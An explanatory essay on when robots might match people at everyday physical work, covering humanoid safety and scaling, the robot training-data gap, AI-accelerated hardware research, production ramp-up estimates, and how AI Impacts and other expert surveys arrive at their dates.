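Part of the argument now looks too strong. Brooks had cited 15 challenges from the roboticist Benjie Holson, who works with him, as examples of what humanoids must be able to do. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them with cameras and no force sensors, as Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He had expected using a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. But a camera on the robot's wrist shows the rubber fingers bending and the bread giving way under the knife, so the model can estimate how hard the robot is pressing.

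Physical Intelligence trained its model on recordings of robots that people steered, not on ordinary video of human hands. So the result shows that a robot can do some delicate tasks without touch sensors, but it doesn't show that a robot could learn them by watching people. The average success rate was only 52%. Holson warns that a robot that can turn one sock might fail with a different sock, or on another table under different lighting.

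### How a fall gets worse with size

People have springy legs, and their tendons store energy from one step to the next. Brooks explains that current humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors that put a lot of energy into correcting a wobble. If the correction works, the legs push against the ground and get rid of the energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the metal legs swing freely with that energy and can injure anyone they hit.

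Brooks then points out that if every length in a robot grows by a factor s, its volume and mass grow by s³. A robot 50% taller has 3.4 times the mass, and one twice as tall has eight times. Brooks concludes that a full-sized humanoid must put about eight times as much energy into balancing as a half-sized one, so a demonstration that feels safe with a small robot is little evidence that a large one is safe. The problem may be worse than this, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only by s². A larger robot therefore needs proportionally thicker legs, which add more mass.

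A factor of eight may be too low for a fall. A robot that topples from standing releases energy of about mgh, where m is its mass, g is gravitational acceleration and h is the height of its centre of mass. Doubling every length multiplies m by eight and h by two, so the energy grows 16 times, or s⁴ for a scale factor s. Eight is correct for the energy of a moving limb, ½mv², if the larger robot's limbs move at the same speed.

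Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. That would rule out much of the work makers have in mind for humanoids, such as helping an old person stand or get into bed.

Makers can reduce the danger from falls by making a robot lighter. NEO is about 168 cm tall and, according to Notebookcheck, weighs 30 kg. If its centre of mass is halfway up, it releases about 250 joules when it falls, compared with about 580 for a 70 kg robot of the same height. That is still about the energy of a 25 kg sack dropped from one metre. Notebookcheck also reports that NEO failed to crack a walnut, apparently because its maker chose gentleness over strength.

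Holson prefers to put arms and a head on a wheeled base, which won't collapse if it loses power but may not be able to climb stairs. Another commenter on Brooks's essay, who apparently works at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, says factories can keep robots away from people. Robots in homes and hospital wards have to work next to people.

### Why easy things are hard for robots

The case for control as the main obstacle begins with Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Physical Intelligence notes that language models can solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard but can't write down the answers with a pencil.

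The usual explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors had to handle objects and cope with physical dangers every day, but almost never needed advanced mathematics. Evolution therefore adapted the human brain to physical tasks, which now feel effortless, while mathematics still takes conscious effort. Because we judge a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes us, we badly underestimate the computation needed to wash a greasy pan.

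People also can't describe the movements they make automatically, so programmers can't write rules for holding a slippery plate. Nobody posts detailed instructions online either, because almost everyone can already do it. The text used to train a language model can therefore include a great deal about washing up but very little about the movements involved.

But robots walk much better than they use their hands, which evolutionary age alone doesn't explain. Walking is far older than using a key, so by that measure it should be harder for robots. Physical Intelligence's second explanation, that Moravec's paradox comes mostly from a shortage of data, fits better because engineers can produce useful training data for walking in simulation.

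The strongest evidence that control matters comes from tests that changed the software but kept the same body. Physical Intelligence's robot completed its challenge tasks in 52% of attempts when the company adapted its pretrained robot model, and in none when it adapted an ordinary vision-language model to the same tasks. In Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes, the success rate was 56% with broad pretraining and 9% without it. Both companies were testing their own products, but a few lucky attempts could not explain differences this large.

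General intelligence does not automatically provide this control. The AI company Anthropic found that language models handled objects far better when they worked through a pretrained robot policy than when they moved the arm themselves. The combination still did somewhat worse than the policy alone, except on tasks the policy could not do by itself, where the strongest models helped.

### The 100,000-year data gap

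Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, estimated the shortage of data in 2025. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), his arithmetic has three steps:

1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model.
2. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, which many robots working at once had collected in less than a year.
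3. At one year of data per calendar year, collecting 100,000 years of data would take 100,000 years.

Goldberg's conversion of data into reading time comes from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) provides a rough check. At 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens a word (a token is a word or part of one), a person reads 23,400 tokens an hour, or about 205 million in a year without sleep. So 100,000 years of reading is about 20 trillion tokens. Sawtell-Rickson's own total, for a smaller amount of text, is 20,000 years, which would still leave a gap of thousands of times.

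On the same scale, other collections of data look like this:

| Data | Years of continuous recording or reading |
|---|---|
| Text and images for a vision-language model (Goldberg's estimate) | 100,000 |
| All the video on YouTube | 35,000 |
| Ambi's parcel-sorting robots over four years | 22 |
| Nvidia's robot dataset of 40,000 hours | 4.6 |
| Physical Intelligence's first 10,000 hours | 1.1 |

The estimate of 100,000 years depends almost entirely on robots continuing to collect data at the present rate, which Goldberg himself doesn't expect. If companies collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the annual amount every year after that, the total after n years would be 2ⁿ − 1 years of data, which passes 100,000 in the seventeenth year. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each recording 20 hours a day, would collect 100,000 years of data in twelve years.

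The calculation also assumes that robots need as much data as language models. They may need less, because a robot model can begin with a vision-language model that can already recognise a teapot. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of new data for most of Holson's tasks. But Holson says that each step towards more varied conditions seems to take about ten times as much data. Nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot would need, and this uncertainty matters more than the exact size of the gap.

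### What the replies have shown by 2026

Simulation is the cheapest way to produce more data, and Goldberg accepts that it works for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on friction and on tiny changes of shape where surfaces meet. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. SkildAI, which pretrains its models on huge numbers of simulations, has shown a robot putting wireless earphones into their case. According to Rivière and Denain, the robot appeared at least three times slower than a person, and SkildAI did not show that it could handle other items. The improvements in the BEHAVIOR contest happened only in simulation.

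YouTube's 35,000 years of video would cover about a third of Goldberg's gap if all of it were usable. Most of it doesn't show anyone handling objects, and software can't yet recover finger movements from ordinary video precisely enough to train robots. Figure's results in unfamiliar homes are the best evidence that data about human behaviour can still help, although the three chores tested depend much less on touch than lighting a match does.

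Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already earn money doing useful work. Ambi's robots gathered their 22 years of data by sorting more than 100 million parcels, but they still drop one a few times an hour and need a person to help. The data is also narrow, averaging about seven seconds per parcel on the same basic job. 1X hopes to collect more varied data by having operators steer NEO in customers' homes. According to DroneXL, 1X's chief executive told The Wall Street Journal that the company can't improve the product without customers' data.

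Cheaper equipment has made it easier to collect data with multi-fingered robot hands. Zhu and colleagues' system for steering a robot hand with touch feedback costs $550, while one earlier system cost more than $10,000. Rayyan and colleagues use a phone and parts that anyone can 3D-print. Neither study shows that a cheap hand can survive years of work.

Touch sensors have helped with some tasks but not others so far. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, adding touch raised a policy's success rate at putting a peg in a hole from 10% to 27%. With 100 attempts for each version, the gain is unlikely to be luck. Touch made no clear difference in placing fruit, a task whose difficulty is more visual. Holson told Scientific American that touch sensors are still more expensive, more delicate and far less developed than cameras. That supports part of Brooks's argument, although cameras have turned out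 to be more capable than either he or Holson expected.

### Five tasks

For two of the five tasks below, the evidence is indirect. No robot has wired a house, and the nearest results involve plugging in cables. Rivière and Denain report a claim by the Chinese battery maker CATL that its humanoids insert connectors on flexible cables with 99% reliability at human speed. An electrician also has to drill, pull cable through walls and work in spaces where they can't see their hands. Having an electrician wire one room through a teleoperated robot would show whether current robot hands are good enough.

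A robot needs good balance as well as strong motors to lift a patient. Notebookcheck reports that NEO can lift 68 kg, more than twice its own weight. But if a 30 kg robot held a 68 kg person 40 cm in front of its ankles, their combined centre of mass would be about 28 cm in front of the ankles, beyond the toes of a human-sized foot. The robot would tip forward unless it leaned well back. A heavier robot would be steadier but more dangerous if it fell on the patient. A wide wheeled base would avoid much of the balance problem, but the robot would still have to support a frail person gently, which is difficult.

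| Task | Main obstacle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Control | Robots with simple grippers already fold towels and T-shirts reliably. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's model folded 50 items it had not seen before in a new home. Speed and difficult garments remain problems. |
| Loading a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen | Control, with a slow body | An operator loaded a few items through NEO in five minutes. Rivière and Denain found no test with a nearly full dishwasher or dried-on food. |
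| Turning an inside-out dress shirt the right way and hanging it up | The gripper, for Physical Intelligence's robot | The company believes the gripper is too wide for the sleeve. A narrower one might leave control as the obstacle. |
| Wiring a house | Probably both | Robots can insert some connectors in accessible places. Only four XPRIZE teams got as far as unscrewing a bolt with a drill, even with a person in control. |
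| Lifting a patient | The body, mainly its safety | Brooks's account of falls and the balance calculation above point this way, but neither is a trial with patients. |

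## How does the slower obstacle move the expected date?

A robot needs both a capable body and capable control to match people at everyday physical work, so the date depends on whichever takes longer to develop. Suppose bodies take longer and still need 200 years of research at today's pace. AI might cut the wait to about 43 years, or only to about 122, depending on how much of the research is physical testing that AI can't speed up. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how much research is left.

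### The later of two dates

Suppose engineers develop bodies and control in parallel, with a good enough body arriving in year B and good enough control in year C. Physical parity, meaning robots that do everyday physical work as well as people, then arrives in the later year, max(B, C). If control is ready in 2032 and the body in 2045, parity comes in 2045. Having control ready by 2028 would not change that date, but having the body ready a year sooner would move it to 2044.

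Forecasters usually have probabilities rather than exact dates. A forecaster might give bodies and control each a 50% chance of being ready by 2040. If the two dates are independent, the chance that both are ready by then is 25%, and if they always move together, it is 50%. It could be below 25% if bodies and control competed for the same money and engineers.

Her median for each part is 2040, but parity requires both. If their dates are independent, her median for parity is the later year by which each part has a 71% chance of being ready, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. If that year is 2050, she can consistently say 2040 when asked about robot software and 2050 when asked about robots doing the work.

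When one part is less likely to be ready than the other, improving its chances raises the chance of parity more. Suppose control has an 80% chance of being ready by 2040, the body has a 30% chance, and the two are independent. The chance of parity by then is 24%. Raising control's chance by 20 points, to 100%, increases the chance of parity to 30%, while adding the same 20 points to the body's chance increases it to 40%.

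Progress in robot bodies and progress in control are probably partly correlated, because better bodies help engineers develop control. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes an example from walking. Researchers had long tried to teach robots to walk by trial and error, but robots with conventional motors broke when they made mistakes. Sangbae Kim of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed motor units with adjustable springiness that could survive the mistakes. He credits the learning method with solving much of the walking problem but says "the hardware was the enabler".

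If hands follow the same pattern, even the later of the two dates is too early. For example, if a suitable hand arrives in 2040 and the control software then needs three years of practice with it, parity comes in 2043, however good the software was with older hands.

A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues the opposite. People can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, so an AI that far surpassed people should be able to do the same, and robotics would become no harder than teleoperation. In the model, the control date would then be the date that AI arrives, and the body would be the only remaining obstacle. The argument is convincing for chores that people can already do through a robot, but less so for pegs and rocks, which human operators struggle with because they can't feel what the robot is touching.

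### When AI speeds up hardware research

Suppose robot hardware in 2026 needs another 30 years of work at today's pace, and AI makes the research five times faster from 2030. Engineers finish 4 years' worth of the work by 2030, leaving 26 years' worth. At five times the speed, the rest takes 5.2 years, so the hardware is ready in about 2035 instead of 2056.

If half of the remaining work is physical testing that AI can't speed up, that half still takes 13 years. The other half shrinks from 13 years to 2.6, so the total is 15.6 years and the date moves to about 2046.

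In general, let W be the years of work left in 2026, r the share of the remaining work that AI can't speed up, and S the speed-up for the rest. The time needed after 2030 is

(W − 4) × (r + (1 − r)/S) years.

With S = 5, the formula gives these dates. The last column shows what happens if AI does everything except the testing instantly.

| Share AI can't speed up | 30 years of work | 200 years of work | 200 years of work, rest instant |
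|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2035 | 2069 | 2030 |
| 10% | 2037 | 2085 | 2050 |
| 50% | 2046 | 2148 | 2128 |
| 70% | 2050 | 2179 | 2167 |
| All | 2056 | 2226 | 2226 |

If 30 years of work remain, the date falls between 2035 and 2056, whatever share of that work AI can't speed up. If 200 years remain, it could fall anywhere from 2069 to 2226, depending on that share. Parity is then more than a century away only if the share is above 36%, or above 49% if AI does the rest instantly.

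The year the speed-up begins matters much less for such long estimates. If AI starts helping in 2040 rather than 2030, the finish comes eight years later if all the work speeds up and four years later if half of it does.

AI could also change which obstacle is slower. Epoch AI names poor transfer to new objects and places as the main bottleneck today, which is mostly a control problem. Suppose that at today's pace control needs 20 more years of work and the body needs 15, so control would finish last, in 2046. If AI can speed up 90% of the control work but only 30% of the body work, control is ready in about 2034 and the body in about 2038, so the body finishes last even though it had less work left.

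### How much of the work resists a speed-up?

The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to research. He guesses that AI could address about 90% of what slows down pure mathematics, which would allow at most a tenfold speed-up. He guesses 30% for commercial aviation, because people would still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of tests, satisfy regulators and set up factories. That would allow a speed-up of at most about 1.4 times. He accepts that the causes of delay overlap and that their shares could change as AI improves.

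Robot hands probably fall between his two cases. Like aircraft, they need prototypes, but a prototype hand costs far less than an airliner. A laboratory can also test the hand without a regulator's permission.

Inference Magazine argues that a large share of robotics research will be hard to speed up. It reports that an average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can lift 9 kg and the Shadow hand, a well-known research model, can lift 4 kg. Closing such gaps may require new materials. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding several, including a touch-sensitive material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it. Another project's artificial muscle contracts when current runs through it, but so far it needs a very high voltage.

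AI could suggest materials and work out where to put the sensors. Somebody would still have to make each sample, and Inference Magazine doubts that a simulation can fully replace a month of intense use. It expects very good AI to reduce the number of rounds of building and testing, but not to eliminate them.

Engineers can sometimes test a month of wear in less than a month. A test rig that closes a robot hand every two seconds, day and night, completes a household robot's 175,000 grasps a year in about four days. Engineers can also test fifty designs at once. It is harder to speed up the aging that hardens a rubber fingertip, or work on a design that depends on the previous test's result. The share of development that is hard to speed up therefore depends partly on how many prototypes someone is willing to pay for.

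An experiment at Nvidia and two American universities gives a rough idea of how much extra robots help. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave each of up to eight robot stations its own coding agent, an AI that writes and runs programs. With human feedback, the agents first wrote routines to reset the scene and judge each attempt. Then, without human help, they changed the robots' training code, tested the changes on real robots, read the results and copied each other's successful ideas.

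Moving from one robot to eight cut the time needed to master a block-pushing task from about five hours to two. For putting pins into holes, the time fell from more than 90 minutes to about 40. Eight times as many robots gave only about 2.5 times the speed, which is the speedup expected under Amdahl's law if about a third of the work could not be shared out. Physics was only part of the cause, because robots also stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code and summarised each other's work. Faster AI could therefore reduce some of that third.

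All three AI agents that Xiao and colleagues compared solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the robot's behaviour varied between attempts. The near-perfect scores on other tasks were achieved with eight retries allowed.

Even a roughly accurate simulation can still replace much of the physical practice. In *SimEX* (2026), from Amazon's robotics researchers, coding agents experimented in a simulator before using a real robot. They learned to fold towels, scan barcodes and handle plates with no human demonstrations and only 10 minutes of real-robot time.

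AI can also greatly speed up the programming. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 set up a four-legged robot and write software for it. Claude took under 10 minutes in total on four tasks. The faster of two human teams had needed 181 minutes, with help from an older Claude model. The people were not roboticists, so an expert would have narrowed the gap. Claude failed to knock a beach ball back to its starting point in a controlled way, and none of the tasks involved designing hardware.

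Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) give reasons for caution in their survey of the field, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. Each physical trial takes robot time, causes wear and may need a person to reset the scene. It is also hard to tell whether an attempt succeeded. In a benchmark they cite, the best of 13 AI judges had a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing would give 50%. They found no physical study that isolated gains from a system improving its own way of improving, and their review did not cover the design of robot bodies.

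The experiments therefore suggest that AI can speed up a good deal of control research, but none of them had AI design and build a better hand. The share of work on robot bodies that AI can't speed up is still debated. Half is plausible for new touch sensors and artificial muscles. But parity would be more than a century away only if far more than a century of work also remained.

The assumption that AI makes the rest five times faster is also uncertain. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which AI gives their companies 900 times as much thinking. The main conclusion was that a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably still hold back progress. If that is true of software research, 900 times as much thinking would not make hardware research 900 times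 faster either.

The two guests in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* also disagree about physical work. They were asked when AI could sustain itself without people. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee has a median of 50 years, still well short of a century, and gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, expects practical barriers to make physical projects much slower than software.

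### From a first success to common use

The model's dates are for when a robot that matches people becomes feasible. If one robot did so in 2035, most homes would still not have one, because manufacturers would have to build many millions more. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots the world could be making each year by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027.

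| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Possible yearly output by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as a central estimate |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | No separate estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, judging by past surges |
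| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is not a reliable trend, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing rather than work. Denain and Rivière therefore also looked at what happened when war suddenly raised demand for other complicated products.

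| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 times |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 times |

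In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They assume that by the end of 2027 the world makes 200,000 humanoids a year and that output doubles every nine months, a growth factor of about 2.5 a year. The shock would raise that factor to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years of growth at that rate, output would be roughly 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, which matches their rounded range of 10 to 30 million.

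They lower that range after looking at factories and parts. With unlimited funding, a new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere, although converting an American car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about as much factory space as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million a year of one important type and 2 million of another. A humanoid needs about six of the first and four of the second, so current output would supply only 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times if demand suddenly jumped.

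More capable hands could make this shortage worse. The estimate assumes fairly simple hands, but Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 motor units in each hand. If other makers followed Tesla, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. So although such hands bring the first success closer, they could delay common use, unless better control makes simple grippers good enough.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Benjamin Todd expects robot production to grow much faster. He starts with humanoids that cost $100,000 each and assumes that the cost falls by 20% each time production doubles. Ten doublings would raise output from 10,000 a year to about 10 million and lower the cost to about $11,000. Todd suggests that converting car factories could raise output to a billion a year within five years.

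Reaching an output of a billion robots a year within five years looks too fast if people do the building. Suppose output reached 10 million a year after three years, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible. Output would then have to grow tenfold in each of the next two years, and even American synthetic rubber production grew less than fivefold a year. Robots that build robots could speed things up, but Denain and Rivière mostly leave this out because it would require many capable robots to be at work already.

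Companies' plans are an unreliable guide to how many robots they build. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Tesla planned to build at least 50,000 humanoids in 2026, and that Agility Robotics has a factory capable of building over 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière put that factory's current output at 150 to 500.

The United States has roughly 130 million homes. If makers built 3 million robots in the first year and doubled output every year, the total built would pass 130 million in the sixth year. But if output levelled off at 10 million a year and each robot lasted five years, no more than 50 million would ever be in use at once. In the earlier example, parity arrives in 2046. If makers then took three years to reach an output of 3 million and doubled it yearly for six more, robots would be in common use by about 2055. Makers who had already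 built factories for less capable robots could get there sooner.

Low prices alone won't make robots common. In July 2026, the 112 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. A robot could meet that description and still do the tasks worse than a person.

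Brooks also thinks people underestimate the work that begins after the first few dozen satisfied customers, and that making a product work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than making it work at first. His example is a Waymo driverless taxi that dropped him off in the wrong place, even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

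## What dates do surveys and forecasting platforms give?

In the newest large survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2042. When the organisers asked about every job instead, the date was 2098. On Metaculus, the median forecast for a general AI system that can also assemble a model car is October 2032. The dates differ so much mainly because the questions had different wording and different respondents. The dates are mostly about competence rather than imitation, because none of the questions was about when a robot could be mistaken for a person.

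### How AI Impacts gets its dates

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors of papers at leading AI venues four times. It asks about human-level machines in two ways:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

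In both cases AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Both definitions cover physical work, so a machine that talks perfectly but can't do jobs such as plumbing wouldn't meet either one.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first, from 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

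| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(AI Impacts first announced the 2022 HLMI date as 2059, in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), and Portfolio still uses that figure.)

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 one. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time between the surveys, and the other 19 come from respondents expecting an earlier date. But expectations have not moved steadily in one direction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of 2040 to 2050 from a survey run in 2012 and 2013. The comparison is loose because the sample and wording were different, but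 the 2024 respondents gave roughly the same date as an earlier group of experts had twelve years before.

A date in the table is not the typical respondent's best guess. AI Impacts calculates it in three steps:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the number of years. The other half get fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supply the probabilities.
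2. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and can have a long tail into the future.
3. It averages the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the event has happened by year t, the group's probability is F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t))/n. The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

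This method limits the influence of any single extreme answer, because someone who gives no chance by 2100 counts the same whether they expect the event in 2200 or 3000. A large minority of sceptics can still make the published date much later than the other respondents would expect. If 40% of respondents give practically no chance before 2200, the group can reach 50% before then only when the other 60% give an average probability of 83% (0.5 divided by 0.6).

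The 2016 answers on FAOL may show this effect. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answer for a 50% chance is 100 years, or 2116, while the combined date is 2136. Some of the 20-year gap probably comes from the respondents who were given fixed years, since they tend to give later dates. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement, so another analyst could get somewhat different dates from the same answers.

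### Why do tasks and jobs get such different dates?

In all four surveys, the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) is more than half a century after the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or shortly after it, because a job is either a set of tasks or one complicated task, and machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job too.

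In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,714 respondents about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, assigning the questions at random. A difference between the two groups of researchers therefore can't explain the gap between the two sets of dates. The groups should have given similar dates if they had understood the questions in the same way.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the gap the weirdest part of the survey. If both dates were right, machines would surpass people at everything and still be unable to do some of their jobs for several generations. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap, but they describe two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before giving their date, the FAOL respondents had to forecast when four occupations would be automated (truck driver, surgeon,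 retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an existing job they thought would be among the last to be automated.

The second difference looks important, because someone who has just spent a minute thinking about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task". Three of the four listed occupations also involve physical work, while the word "task" may make an AI researcher think of the software tasks used to test models. If so, much of the gap is the extra time that researchers allow for robots when they are reminded that the question includes them. Nobody has tested this, although it would be easy to give some respondents the FAOL question without the lead-in.

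Some respondents may also have misread the question. AI Impacts told them to ignore adoption, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists writing a review can make this mistake, researchers answering a survey could easily have made it too.

The wording of the question alone can change the forecast from decades to about a century. Counting from 2026, the 2023 survey gives a wait of 21 or 90 years, depending on the wording, and the 2022 survey gives 34 or 138. A writer could accurately cite the 2022 survey as showing that experts expect human-level machines within a few decades, or that they expect them to take more than a century.

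The dates also depend on the format of the question. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years ahead, while the answers of those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years ahead. The published date of 2047 combines these two results, roughly 2040 and 2057. AI Impacts found an effect in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

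The 2023 survey also contains a third, less direct estimate. AI Impacts asked respondents how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they started working in it. Someone who had seen half the distance covered in ten years would expect the rest to take another ten at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. The economist Robin Hanson used this method to argue for a wait of centuries. It gives a separate date for each area, and machines won't reach human level at everything until they reach it in the slowest area.

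Other forecasts based on judgement are also much closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. Grace and colleagues list 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety and 2040 from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, against 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL in their own survey. The FAOL date is the outlier but could still be right. Anyone mainly interested in physical work has some reason to take it seriously, because respondents to that version of the question had to think about surgeons and truck drivers first.

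### Laundry, LEGO and house wiring

AI Impacts also asks about particular tasks, which are easier to check. Its 2023 survey covered 39 tasks and collected about 250 estimates for each. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could make a machine do it within a year if it chose to. A robot that folds laundry would count even if it worked only in a laboratory.

The survey gives no date for passing as human in conversation because none of its 39 tasks is a Turing test. The closest is providing banking services by telephone, which a machine could do competently without convincing callers that it is a person.

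The table shows some of the milestones related to language and physical work. Grace and colleagues plot most of their results on a chart that runs to about 2035, and the milestones expected later on a chart that covers a longer period.

| Milestone | 50% date in the 2023 survey | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a good high-school history essay | No later than about 2035 | Met, since language models do this routinely |
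| Folding laundry | By 2033 | Partly met. Robots reliably fold towels, napkins and T-shirts, but are less reliable with jeans and usually much slower than people |
| Assembling LEGO from instructions | No later than about 2035 | Unclear. In the related task of furniture assembly, robots have managed only fragments |
| Beating people in a 5 km city race on two legs | No later than about 2035 | Unclear. Organisers planned a Beijing half-marathon with more than 100 humanoids in April 2026, but taking part is not the same as beating people |
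| Wiring a house | After 2033 | Not met. Robots can plug in some cables |

Respondents expected 33 of the 39 tasks to have at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected house wiring to take longer, which fits the evidence that wiring would challenge both a robot's hands and its control. They also expected retail sales, which combines conversation with handling goods, to become fully automatable by about the mid-2030s.

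AI Impacts' October 2023 survey gave a future date for the history essay, even though GPT-4 had been available for seven months. The method had to produce a future date, because AI Impacts kept the milestones from 2016 whether or not a machine had already reached them, and a gamma distribution only covers time after the survey. A milestone that machines have already met can therefore look several years away.

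Grace and colleagues compare the 2023 answers for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and find that the expected date moved later for 15 of them. This doesn't show clearly whether the researchers had been too optimistic. If the 2016 respondents expected a task to be achieved in 2021, anyone answering in 2023 had to give a later date, even if a machine had already done it in 2020. Some of the shift reflects slower progress than expected and some reflects only the later survey date, but the count of 15 doesn't separate the two.

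OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL 48 years earlier. The average date for the 32 tasks that appeared in identical form in both surveys moved by only one year, and 11 of them moved later. Some difference is to be expected, because tasks only a few years away have less room to move. Still, respondents changed their forecasts far more for machines in general than for specific tasks, which is consistent with the distant dates depending partly on the mood in the field.

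### A panel that leaves out physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's report, defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that job's useful non-physical tasks. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour.

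The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

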